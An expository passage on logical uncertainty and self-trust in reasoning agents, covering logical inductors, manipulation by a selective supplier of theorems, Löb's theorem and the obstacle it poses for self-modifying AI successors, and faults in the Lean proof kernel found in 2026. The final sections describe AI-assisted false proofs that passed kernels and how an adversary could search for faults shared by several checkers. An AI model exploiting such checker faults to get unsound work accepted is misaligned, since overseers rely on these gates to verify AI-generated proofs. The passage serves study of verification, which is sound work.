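If ZFC were the base theory, the probability of Con(PA) would tend to 1, because ZFC proves Con(PA), but the same problem would then arise for Con(ZFC). One can also start with a logical inductor over PA and condition on Con(PA), by dividing the probability of "A and Con(PA)" by the probability of Con(PA). The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor over PA with Con(PA). But conditioning on the negation of Con(PA) also produces a logical inductor, even though that axiom is false. Logical induction therefore doesn't determine which axiom to add, only how to reason after adding one.

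### Can the market reward fruitful axioms?

Suppose the base theory proves that an axiom A implies a statement S, and A and S have probabilities 0.2 and 0.5. If someone then proves S, ordinary conditioning raises the probability of A to 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. A logical inductor's probabilities may change in a similar way, but the logical induction criterion does not require this on any particular day. In the limit, every consequence of A that the base theory proves has probability 1. Coherence then requires only that A's probability be at most 1, so these consequences do not favour A over a consistent rival. If V = L and the existence of a measurable cardinal are each consistent with ZFC, a logical inductor over ZFC assigns each a positive probability in the limit.

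A trader can profit from an axiom's predictions without believing the axiom, so an axiom can be useful in the market even if its price stays low. For example, a trader could use a large cardinal axiom to predict which sentences ZFC will eventually prove. If the predictions were reliable, they would influence the prices of similar sentences before their proofs appeared. This resembles the hidden use that Kant's interviewees described.

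Unification has a more direct effect. If ZFC proves that A implies D, the limiting price of D is at least that of A. If two incompatible axioms both imply D, the limiting price of D is at least the sum of theirs. For example, if the axioms have limiting prices of 0.1 and 0.2, D's is at least 0.3. Determinacy in L(ℝ) follows from incompatible axioms, so the theorems proving this can raise the lower bound on its limiting price. This fits Koellner's view that an implication transfers support that one side already has. But the criterion does not explain why the axioms' prices should be 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.001 and 0.002.

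A logical inductor also cannot learn from experience that unified or fruitful axioms tend to be true. It can learn frequencies for sentences that the base theory eventually settles. For example, if far-off digits of π are hard to predict, it assigns a probability of about 0.10 to the claim that such a digit is a 7. It has no such record for independent axioms, because the base theory never proves or refutes them.

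The limiting probability of any sentence that the base theory does not refute is at least C × 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a positive constant. This minimum is higher for simpler sentences, but Con(PA) and its negation are almost equally simple, so it barely helps to choose between them.

### What the guarantees leave open

The guarantees concern only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can replace all of a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. For example, it would still satisfy the criterion if every price on day 23 were set to 0, so the criterion does not constrain the price of Con(ZFC) on any particular day.

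There is also no algorithm that can calculate, for every theorem, how long its price will take to come close to 1. Such an algorithm could also be used to decide which sentences are theorems. To test a sentence, one would search for a proof while watching for a price too low for a theorem at that stage. One of the two searches would always succeed, because every non-theorem has a limiting price below 1. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about probabilities known only in the limit applies here too.

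The limiting prices of independent sentences can also depend on how the algorithm weights the traders. Listing the traders in a different order changes the weights, and the criterion does not determine which order is best. The theory therefore gives no number for how confident a mathematician should be in Woodin cardinals today. It does show that a computable method can raise a statement's probability as attempts to refute it fail, without giving every theorem probability 1 from the start. *Math for AI safety* (Levine 2026) presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent with limited computing power should assign probabilities before it has a proof.

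### Resisting a selective supplier of proofs

Mathematicians see a selected sample of theorems, and someone could choose the sample to mislead them. In *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Abram Demski considers a reasoner that starts with computable probabilities and updates them in the ordinary way on each theorem it sees. Someone who shows it only proved statements can still push its probability for an undecided sentence up or down.

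The supplier lowers the probability of A by finding a theorem B to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most 1/2 if A is true. Such a theorem always exists. Otherwise, comparing these probabilities with 1/2 would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do. Since B is provable, so is "A implies B", and the supplier shows the reasoner this implication. The implication rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, which cuts the odds of A by at least half.

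Suppose A starts at 0.50 and each new B has probability 0.40 if A is true. The probability of A falls to about 0.29 after one implication, 0.14 after two, and 0.06 after three. The supplier can push it back up by doing the same with the negation of A, and can repeat this forever. A commenter on Demski's post compares the effect to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, an implausible theorem about cutting up a ball.

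Demski's post explains Sam Eisenstat's method for limiting such manipulation. The reasoner treats true sentences as if they were drawn one at a time from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence some weight. It excludes any draw that contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a machine can check. As long as A is compatible with everything seen so far, the next draw could be A, so the probability that A is true is at least μ(A). That probability is also at most 1 − μ(not A) as long as "not A" remains compatible. These bounds hold no matter how many one-sided implications the reasoner sees.

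The probabilities also converge as the reasoner sees more theorems, even if whoever supplies the theorems chooses their order. For any sentence A, some finite set of sentences has so much of the weight that nature would almost certainly draw A or its negation before any sentence outside the set. Once the reasoner knows the logical relations within the set, a new theorem about other sentences can hardly change the probability of A.

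The protection is weak for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For almost all the others, a supplier may be able to move the probability between nearly 0 and nearly 1 before it converges. The reasoner also never infers that the supplier is biased, so even after a long run of theorems chosen to discredit A, it still assigns probabilities as if the next sentence will come from μ.

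Logical inductors also resist this kind of manipulation, because the probabilities they assign converge whatever order the theorems appear in, but they are not Bayesian reasoners with a fixed prior. Demski still regards logical induction as the best available account of logical uncertainty, and presents Eisenstat's method as a sign that simple sampling processes might achieve more of logical induction's properties.

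## How a reasoner can trust its own soundness or a stronger system

A logical inductor can become confident in theorems before anyone proves them, but a cautious machine may act only on proofs. Suppose such a machine reasons in a formal theory T, and another machine reports that T proves a sentence A. To act on A without reading the proof, the first machine needs the principle "if T proves A, then A". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this principle for A only if T proves A itself.

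### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory that contains PA, and write □A for the arithmetical sentence "T proves A". Löb's theorem says that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. The proof uses three facts about provability:

- *Necessitation:* if T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a finite computation.
- *Distribution:* T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B.
- *Introspection:* T proves □A → □□A, which is necessitation carried out inside T.

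The proof has eight steps.

1. Suppose T proves □A → A.
2. Gödel's coding provides a sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → A. In effect, L is the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then A".
3. T proves L → (□L → A). By necessitation and distribution, T proves □L → □(□L → A), and by distribution again, □L → (□□L → □A).
4. By introspection, T proves □L → □□L, so T proves □L → □A.
5. Combining this with step 1, T proves □L → A.
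6. T proves that □L → A is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
7. By necessitation, T proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves A.

By Löb's theorem, if T proved □A → A for every sentence A, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. So a consistent T cannot prove, for every sentence A, that A is true if T proves it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where A is 0 = 1, since □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T), the statement that T is consistent.

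### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied AI systems that build their own successors in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They focused on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the most straightforward model, Löb's theorem prevents this approval, a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

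*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this kind. The agent makes an observation and has a default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted program, the suggester, may propose a different action together with a formal proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes that T's theorems are true can see that this agent does at least as well as the default.

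Now suppose the proposed action is to replace the agent with a successor of the same design, which checks proofs in a theory T′. Suppose also that T proves the successor's default actions would be at least as good as the agent's present default. The agent still has to prove that whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's default.

1. The successor either takes its default action or takes some action a after checking a proof in T′ that a is at least as good.
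2. If it takes the default, there is nothing more to prove.
3. Otherwise, T′ proves that a is at least as good as the default.
4. Therefore a is at least as good as the default.

T can prove everything up to step 3 by analysing the successor's program. Step 4 needs the principle "if T′ proves that a is at least as good as the default, then it is" for every action a that the successor might take. If T′ is T, Löb's theorem implies that T can prove this principle only if it proves outright that every such action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available.

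The same reasoning shows why T′ has to be weaker. Suppose T proves that a particular action is worse than the default. Given the principle in step 4, T can then prove that T′ does not prove the opposite. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so T has proved that T′ is consistent. If T′ had at least the consistency strength of T, T would prove its own consistency, which is impossible if T is consistent.

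An agent could avoid step 4 by predicting exactly what its successor will do and checking that action directly. But agents usually build a successor to find better actions than they can find themselves. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for trusting a future self to pursue one's goals without being able to predict its decisions. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer study by Fallenstein and Soares, presents this as one part of keeping self-improving systems aligned with human interests.

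The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is better than continuing unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine cannot approve a new machine that uses the same theory. It also has trouble proving that any action is strictly better than continuing, because it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so by continuing it might happen to approve the best possible action.

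### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent an axiom that its own proofs are reliable does not remove the obstacle, because the resulting theory is inconsistent by Löb's theorem. The procrastination paradox shows how such trust can lead to a bad decision.

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. If it trusts that later proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so it can safely wait now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent waits forever.

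An agent that uses ZFC without the extra axiom cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. So the Löbian obstacle also prevents a mistake. A solution must let agents approve good successors without letting them rely on an endless series of promises.

### Chains of weaker theories

The simplest solution gives each agent a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus uniform reflection for Tₙ, which states that whatever Tₙ proves about any number is true. All these theories are consistent if ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. The drawback is that each rewrite weakens the theory, and the agent can justify only seven rewrites this way.

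Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that all Π1 theorems of the next are true. Each theory therefore proves that the next is consistent, so consistency strength falls at every step. This descent can continue forever because the order of all theories by strength is not well-founded, as the cautious versions of ZFC also show. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, notes that the theories' deductive power never falls below a level fixed in advance.

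The endless chain works only for Π1 goals. "The AI never destroys the world" is a Π1 goal if a computer can simulate the environment, because one can check the claim separately for each point in time. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not a Π1 goal, because no finite period of waiting would refute it.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to comparisons of total reward. Each future reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less, so that the total has a known upper limit. After adding up an action's rewards to some time, one therefore knows the most that later rewards could add. A new action is at least as good as the default exactly when, for every pair of times, the new action's rewards up to the first time, plus the most that could follow, are at least the default's rewards up to the second. If the rewards are computable, a finite calculation can check each pair,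 so the claim that the new action is at least as good is Π1.

### Parametric polymorphism

A different method, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. In a simple version, the theory T is PA plus a symbol κ for an unspecified natural number and the following axiom for each statement φ(κ): if κ is greater than 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1) is true. Each agent acts only if T proves that its action will keep the world safe for the next κ steps.

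Suppose an agent can show that the present step is safe and that its successor will follow the same rule, acting only if T proves that the world will be safe for κ further steps. If κ is greater than 0, the first agent can use the axiom to conclude that the world will be safe for κ − 1 of those steps. Adding the present step gives κ safe steps in total. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. So the first agent can approve the successor, and the successor can approve another in the same way.

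T proves that it is consistent if κ is greater than 0, but does not prove its consistency outright. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no content, so everything T proves is true when κ is 0. The axioms are then also true when κ is 1, and by the same argument for every larger number. So if T proves that the world will be safe for κ steps, the world will be safe for any number of steps.

Someone who trusts T can draw that conclusion, but the agents cannot draw it inside T, so they have to accept a guarantee for an unspecified number of steps instead of for all time. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, parametric polymorphism also avoids the procrastination paradox. The essay still describes the problem as unsolved, partly because agents need to trust proofs they find elsewhere in their environment, not only those of approved successors.

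### Weaver's notion of assertibility

Weaver describes a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems in M's own theory. If the assistant reports a proof of A, M can infer only that A is provable. M has to check the whole proof before acting on A, even though it knows the check will succeed. M can have the same difficulty with its own work if it has a short proof that A is provable but the shortest proof of A is too long to write out.

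The designers could program M to treat "A is provable" as permission to do whatever A permits. This handles both cases but not all similar ones. M might prove "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either part. It might also prove that every instance A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable without proving the general claim, as PA does when the general claim is its own consistency.

Weaver proposes adding a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. Among its rules are:

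- if A, then A is assertible;
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is;
- a claim about all numbers is assertible exactly when all its instances are;
- if "if A then B" and A are both assertible, so is B.

The system has no axiom that every assertible sentence is true, and it does not assume "A or not A" when A contains the new predicate. Both omissions matter for a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first rule in the list, which contradicts L. So L is false. If assertible sentences had to be true, it would follow that L is not assertible, which would make L true. Without that assumption, this argument does not lead to a contradiction.

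The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. It has an axiom that its other axioms are assertible, the rule "if A, then A is assertible" shows that this axiom is assertible too, and the rules of inference preserve assertibility. The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not violate Gödel's theorem, because the theory cannot infer that it is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible.

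Weaver then adds a rule that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. M can now act on its assistant's report, since anything provable is assertible. It can also act on "either A is true or A is provable", because in both cases A is assertible.

The theory never proves that its assertible sentences are true. The designers take this on trust when they adopt the rule for action. Weaver proves that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. Consistency is not enough, because if the original theory is PA with the negation of Con(PA), the enlarged theory proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. A machine that followed the rule could then justify any action that some sentence permits.

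Trusting a successor that acts independently is harder than trusting an assistant that only proves theorems. For this case, Weaver uses an endless sequence of unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., each exactly 1 larger than the next. The first agent acts only if it can prove a statement in which "it is assertible that" appears κ₁ times before "this action will succeed". The second agent needs only κ₂ repetitions. Reasoning about the second agent's proof adds one repetition, which brings the total to κ₁, so the first agent can approve it. All the agents use the same theory, but it has only nonstandard models, because ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease by 1 forever. Weaver thinks some oddity of this kind is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

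*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead considers agents that have true knowledge and strong evidence for their beliefs but do not always know whether they know something, so Löb's proof does not work for them. This may describe people well, but it does not help a machine that accepts exactly the theorems of a formal theory containing PA, because such a theory automatically meets all three conditions on provability that the proof needs.

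### Nearly accurate beliefs about one's own probabilities

A reasoner that uses probabilities does not need to prove that its conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that □A and □(A → B) do not together imply □B when □A means "A has probability at least 0.9". If A and "if A then B" each have probability 0.9, B may have a probability of only 0.8.

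In the same year Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a probability function could describe itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a way round Tarski's theorem. They start with a theory such as ZFC and add a symbol P for the probability function itself. They then show that some coherent P gives every theorem of the original theory probability 1 and obeys the following principle for every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b:

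If a < P(A) < b, then P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(A) < b".

If A has probability 0.7, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and within any narrower interval around 0.7. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows why the small error is necessary. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the probability of G is less than 0.5". If the probability of G were above 0.5, the system would be certain of that, so it would give G probability 0, which is a contradiction. If the probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that too and would give G probability 1, which is also a contradiction. So G has probability exactly 0.5. If the system were certain of this exact value, it would be certain that G is false and would again contradict itself. It avoids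 this because it is certain only that the probability is within an arbitrarily small error of 0.5.

The system trusts each particular statement about its probabilities to within any margin greater than zero. But it cannot give probability 1 to the general claim that it obeys the principle, because that leads to a contradiction. The proof that such a system exists uses a fixed-point theorem and, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes, does not show how to compute it. No algorithm can compute it, because no algorithm computes a coherent assignment of probabilities for a theory that contains arithmetic. This kind of trust also does not guarantee good decisions. Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proofs.

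### Self-trust for logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues proved a different self-trust theorem for logical inductors, which an algorithm can compute. The theorem concerns a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out quickly, a threshold p, and a later day chosen for each day n. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes on day n that it will give φₙ a probability above p on the later day, then under that supposition it should already give φₙ a probability of at least p.

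The exact statement uses a score that is 0 if the later price is at most p, 1 if it is at least p + δ for some small δ, and in between otherwise. A second score is the same, except that it is set to 0 if φₙ is false. The inductor's expected value for the second score on day n is at least p times its expected value for the first, apart from an error that tends to 0 as n grows. For example, if p is 0.9 and the first expected value is 0.6, the second must be at least about 0.54.

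The gradual score is needed because of sentences like "my later price for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor learned that the later price would be above 0.5, it should conclude that the sentence is false, so it should not give it a probability of at least 0.5. A gradual score avoids this problem because the prices of such sentences tend to 0.5 and the inductor cannot predict whether they will be above or below it.

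The inductor therefore trusts its own later prices over a long sequence of questions, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular day. It does not show that the base theory is sound or even consistent, and over PA the limiting price of Con(PA) remains below 1. It also does not cover a successor that sets its probabilities by some other method.

Trusting beliefs is also different from trusting decisions. *Embedded Agency* notes that the results on Vingean reflection cover only limited decision procedures, such as agents that look for an acceptable outcome rather than the best one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch theorems for agents that maximize expected utility and choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

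One version of the agent chooses all its responses together, as a single policy. If self-modification matters only through its effect on behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without self-modification can produce the same behaviour. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one calculation, so no part of it has to trust another.

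A more realistic version chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses a button twice without remembering its other choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2. The theorem for this version assumes that no such coordination failure occurs. Demski and colleagues call this assumption unjustifiable, because it amounts to assuming the agent believes its own decisions are good.

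### Credence in a stronger theory's theorems

Suppose a reasoner wants to use a theory T that is stronger than its own, such as ZFC with infinitely many Woodin cardinals. The reasoner cannot prove that T is consistent, but it can assign some credence c to T's consistency, based on failed attempts to refute T and other evidence. How confident should it be in a Π1 theorem S of T? The answer below is an inference from the rules of probability and the fact that consistent theories with basic arithmetic prove no false Π1 sentences, not a theorem from Weaver or from Garrabrant and colleagues.

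1. T proves S.
2. Since basic arithmetic can prove that fact about Π1 sentences, it proves "if T is consistent, then S".
3. In a coherent assignment, a consequence is at least as probable as the statement that implies it.
4. The credence in S should therefore be at least c.

If c = 0.95, the reasoner should give S a credence of at least 0.95. The credence may be higher, because S could be true even if T is inconsistent. If the reasoner would give S a credence of 0.5 in that case, its total credence is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975.

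The same bound applies to all of T's Π1 theorems together, since the consistency of T implies every one of them. A reasoner who uses a hundred such theorems can be at least 95% confident that all of them are true. For a hundred independent claims with a credence of 0.95 each, the credence that all were true would be only about 0.006.

The value of c can change when the reasoner learns what T proves. Suppose it starts with a credence of 0.95 in Con(T) and 0.2 in S, and treats the two as independent. It then learns that T proves S, which rules out the case where T is consistent and S is false. That case had probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, which leaves 0.24 for the remaining cases. The credence in S rises to 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.83, and that in Con(T) falls to 0.19 ÷ 0.24, or about 0.79. The bound still holds, but with the new value of c.

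Consistency gives no such bound for more complex theorems, because a consistent theory such as PA with the negation of Con(PA) can prove false statements. The reasoner needs a separate credence for each kind of soundness it relies on. The numbers in the table are illustrative, but they cannot increase down the table, because each assumption implies those above it.

| Theorem of T | Assumption needed | Credence in the assumption |
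|---|---|---|
| Every number has a checkable property | T is consistent | 0.95 |
| Some number has a checkable property | T proves no false sentence of this form | 0.93 |
| Any other arithmetical sentence | All arithmetical theorems of T are true | 0.90 |
| A sentence about arbitrary sets | The axioms of T are true | 0.50 |

The theorem that the periods of Laver tables grow without bound needs only the assumption in the second row. ZFC with I3 proves, for each number, that some table has a larger period. If all of these existence claims are true, the periods grow without bound.

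### Keeping track of assumptions

A reasoner who uses T should therefore record "S, if T is consistent" rather than just S. This too is an inference from the calculation.

If the reasoner later finds a contradiction in T, it can use the labels to find the conclusions it must reconsider. A theorem that also has a proof in PA is still supported by that proof.

The labels also keep incompatible theories separate. ZFC + CH and ZFC + ¬CH are equiconsistent, so a reasoner can be 95% confident that both are consistent and use the Π1 theorems of both. If it stored all their theorems without labels, it would have both CH and ¬CH, and could derive any statement.

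Finally, labels help the reasoner keep track of small risks that it would otherwise ignore when it treats likely statements as certain. Suppose it has 0.95 credence that a theory is consistent and accepts the theory as certain. It then adds a stronger axiom, again with 0.95 credence that the axiom is consistent with what it has already accepted, and treats the result as certain too. After 14 such steps, the credence that the final theory is consistent is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49, but a reasoner without labels would still treat all its conclusions as certain.

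The calculation also suggests how a probabilistic agent can trust its successors. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that its own theory T is consistent, and each successor acts only if T proves the Π1 claim that the action will never cause a disaster. If the successors follow this rule and T describes their environment correctly, the agent can be at least 95% confident that none of their actions will ever cause a disaster, no matter how many successors there are. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the agent relies on a credence in Con(T) rather than a proof of it.

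### Trained language models

Löb's theorem applies to formal theories, which contain everything that follows from their axioms. The statements that a language model accepts do not form such a theory. A model may accept A and "if A then B" but reject B, and its answers can change with the wording of a question. If a model claims that its proofs are reliable, Löb's theorem does not imply a contradiction. The claim may still be wrong, and measuring how often the proofs fail would test it.

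Research on self-checking models studies error rates. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) examines small models that check their own reasoning steps without using natural language, and proves that checking improves their results if verification errors stay within certain bounds. Suppose, for example, that a model's answers are right 60% of the time, and its check accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The check then accepts 62% of all answers, made up of 54% that are right and 8% that are wrong, so about 87% of accepted answers are right. If the check also accepted 90% of wrong answers, only 60% of accepted answers would be right, the same as without checking.

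*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement depends on self-reference, and examines what formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound instead of degenerating. The ability to build a better successor is different from having good reason to trust one, and a reasoner could have either without the other.

The theorems about ideal provers apply more directly when a language model works with a proof checker. The model is then the untrusted suggester in Fallenstein and Soares's setup, and the combined system accepts only theorems of a fixed formal theory. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin 2026) proposes this arrangement for programs that modify themselves. A language model, a person or a search procedure proposes each change with evidence that the change meets some requirement, and a small trusted program called a gate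 checks the evidence.

Amin built an example from a tower of interpreters, each of which runs the program below it and can be changed from below. A gate accepts a change only if it comes with a Lean proof that it adds new behaviour without altering what already worked. One accepted change gives meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because the required proof does not exist.

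The gate avoids the Löbian obstacle by checking a full proof of every change, so it never has to assume that the proposer's reasoning is sound in general. The drawback, as with Weaver's machine M and its assistant, is that someone has to supply each proof in full. In Amin's tower, the program can also change a gate's requirements, but only through the gate one level up. If a proposed change replaced the theory in which a gate checks proofs, the gate above would need a reason to trust the new theory, and Löb's theorem would again limit what that higher gate could prove. Amin lists the proof theory of such repeated reflection among the open questions.

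## What proof checkers used by AI systems take on trust

Amin's gates check their proofs in Lean, so anyone who relies on a gate also relies on Lean. Many mathematicians rely on it too, because AI systems now write formal proofs too long for anyone to read. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took people about 20 work-years and came to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

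When Lean accepts a proof, four things can still be wrong:

- Lean's theory may be inconsistent, or may prove false statements.
- The program that checks proofs may contain a mistake, and so accept a proof that the theory does not allow.
- The compiler or the hardware may make a correct program give a wrong answer.
- The formal statement may differ from the one the mathematician had in mind.

### The kernel and its theory

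In Lean's type theory, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks a proof by checking that the object has the type its author claims. People usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands that work out the details and build the object. According to Lean's documentation, a mistake in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks the result. The same applies to a mistake by a language model that writes proofs.

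Types belong to larger types called universes. Girard found that a type of all types leads to a contradiction, so Lean avoids one by having an infinite series of universes, each belonging to the next.

The universes give the theory about the same strength as a series of inaccessible cardinals. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to build sets inside this kind of type theory. In his construction, a set is a type of labels together with a member set for each label. With choice and enough universes, these sets satisfy ZFC with any chosen finite number of inaccessibles. In 2019 Mario Carneiro did the reverse and built a model of Lean's theory out of sets, using the stages Vκ for inaccessible κ as universes. *Lean4Lean*, a later paper on verifying a proof checker, gives the model's exact assumption as ZFC plus, for each finite n, the axiom that n inaccessible cardinals exist.

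This list of axioms is slightly weaker than the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessibles. If the single axiom holds, then for each n there is an inaccessible κ with exactly n inaccessibles below it, and the stage Vκ is a model of ZFC with n inaccessibles. A contradiction from the list would use only finitely many of its axioms, and some such Vκ satisfies them all, so the list is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, the list cannot prove its own consistency.

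Equiconsistent theories need not prove the same theorems. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino illustrate this with the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. The conjecture is not a Π1 sentence, so a consistent theory could prove it even if it were false. They proved that Lean's theory and ZFC with these inaccessibles prove exactly the same sentences about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. Someone who believes that the inaccessibles exist can therefore believe a Lean proof of the conjecture.

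The theorem requires "natural number" to mean the same thing in both theories. Lean can also construct a model of ZFC in which Con(ZFC) is false and some natural numbers are nonstandard. Bresolin and Mamino therefore proved that Lean's natural numbers match those in Werner's sets, and that Carneiro's model interprets them as the ordinary natural numbers of set theory.

### Why most theorems need less

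A proof in Lean is finite, so it uses only finitely many universes and needs only finitely many inaccessibles. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute suggested that if the proof of an arithmetical theorem uses n universes, the theorem should follow from ZFC with n + k inaccessibles, for some constant k (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024).

For most theorems this bound is much too high, because mathematicians use universes for convenience. But a theorem whose proof needs few universes can still be strong. Carneiro's recent proof that ZF is consistent needs only two. A participant in another discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) points out that Fermat's Last Theorem and Con(ZFC) are both Π1 sentences, so the form of a theorem does not show its strength. To find out how much a proof needs, someone has to rework it with smaller sets in place of the universes.

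Lean can print the axioms that a proof uses, but the list shows only what that proof happens to use. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line proof about even numbers that uses the axiom of choice in Lean 4.36.0 but not in Lean 4.35.0. The newer version fills in a small step with a different fact from its library, whose own proof uses choice.

The best reason to think that most theorems need much less than Lean assumes is Feferman's argument that weak axioms are enough for most mathematics. If someone found a contradiction that depended on several inaccessibles, mathematicians could probably rebuild most of Lean's library in a weaker theory. Until they did, a proof accepted by Lean would no longer show that a new theorem was true, because anyone could use the contradiction to prove anything.

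### Kernel faults in July and August 2026

According to *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness fault in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its release history. Breitner, who works for the organization that develops Lean, recalls that people found very few such faults for many years. That changed in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them.

According to Lean's 2026 release notes, Patrick Hulin found one fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers released a fix on July 22. The fault did not affect the procedure they recommend for checking suspicious proofs.

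Three days later Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. The official kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

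Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that each kernel had its own fault. The official kernel left out a check on certain complicated definitions. Nanoda made that check but left out an unrelated one, and the false proof relied on both omissions. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The developers posted a correction an hour later. Nanoda's fault had been found, and corrected in Bailey's project, about a week before the report.

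Ordinary use of Lean would not have triggered the fault in the official kernel, because another part of Lean would have rejected the faulty definition first. But a kernel also has to withstand deliberate attempts, by people or programs, to get a false proof accepted. Lean's reference manual groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with malicious ones. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel fault unless someone asked it to.

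After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more bugs in the official kernel. It found several. Nanoda caught all of them, and the developers fixed them. On August 24, De Moura published a second postmortem about the wider search for kernel bugs.

### Checkers that fail together

Lean's developers argued in a June 2026 presentation that disagreements between independent kernels reveal faults that neither would catch alone. That is a good reason to use several kernels, but they protect less well against someone who is searching for a false proof.

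Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent. An invalid proof chosen at random then has a one-in-a-million chance of passing both. But someone who wants to get an invalid proof past both kernels can search for one that exploits a fault in each, and may find it if it exists. The risk then depends on the chance that both kernels have usable faults, which could be much higher than one in a million.

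People may also discover the faults at about the same time. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Breitner suggests that people found both faults then because models able to find them had just become available. If so, even kernels with nothing in common can become vulnerable at the same time.

Some kernels have a lot in common. Lean4lean, the checker described in the paper of the same name, follows the official kernel's code. Its documentation, *Lean-for-Lean*, warns that it probably shares some of the official kernel's mistakes, and Lean4lean did have the fault behind the Collatz disproof. Breitner counts 36 checkers in an online collection, but two checkers provide less evidence when they share a design.

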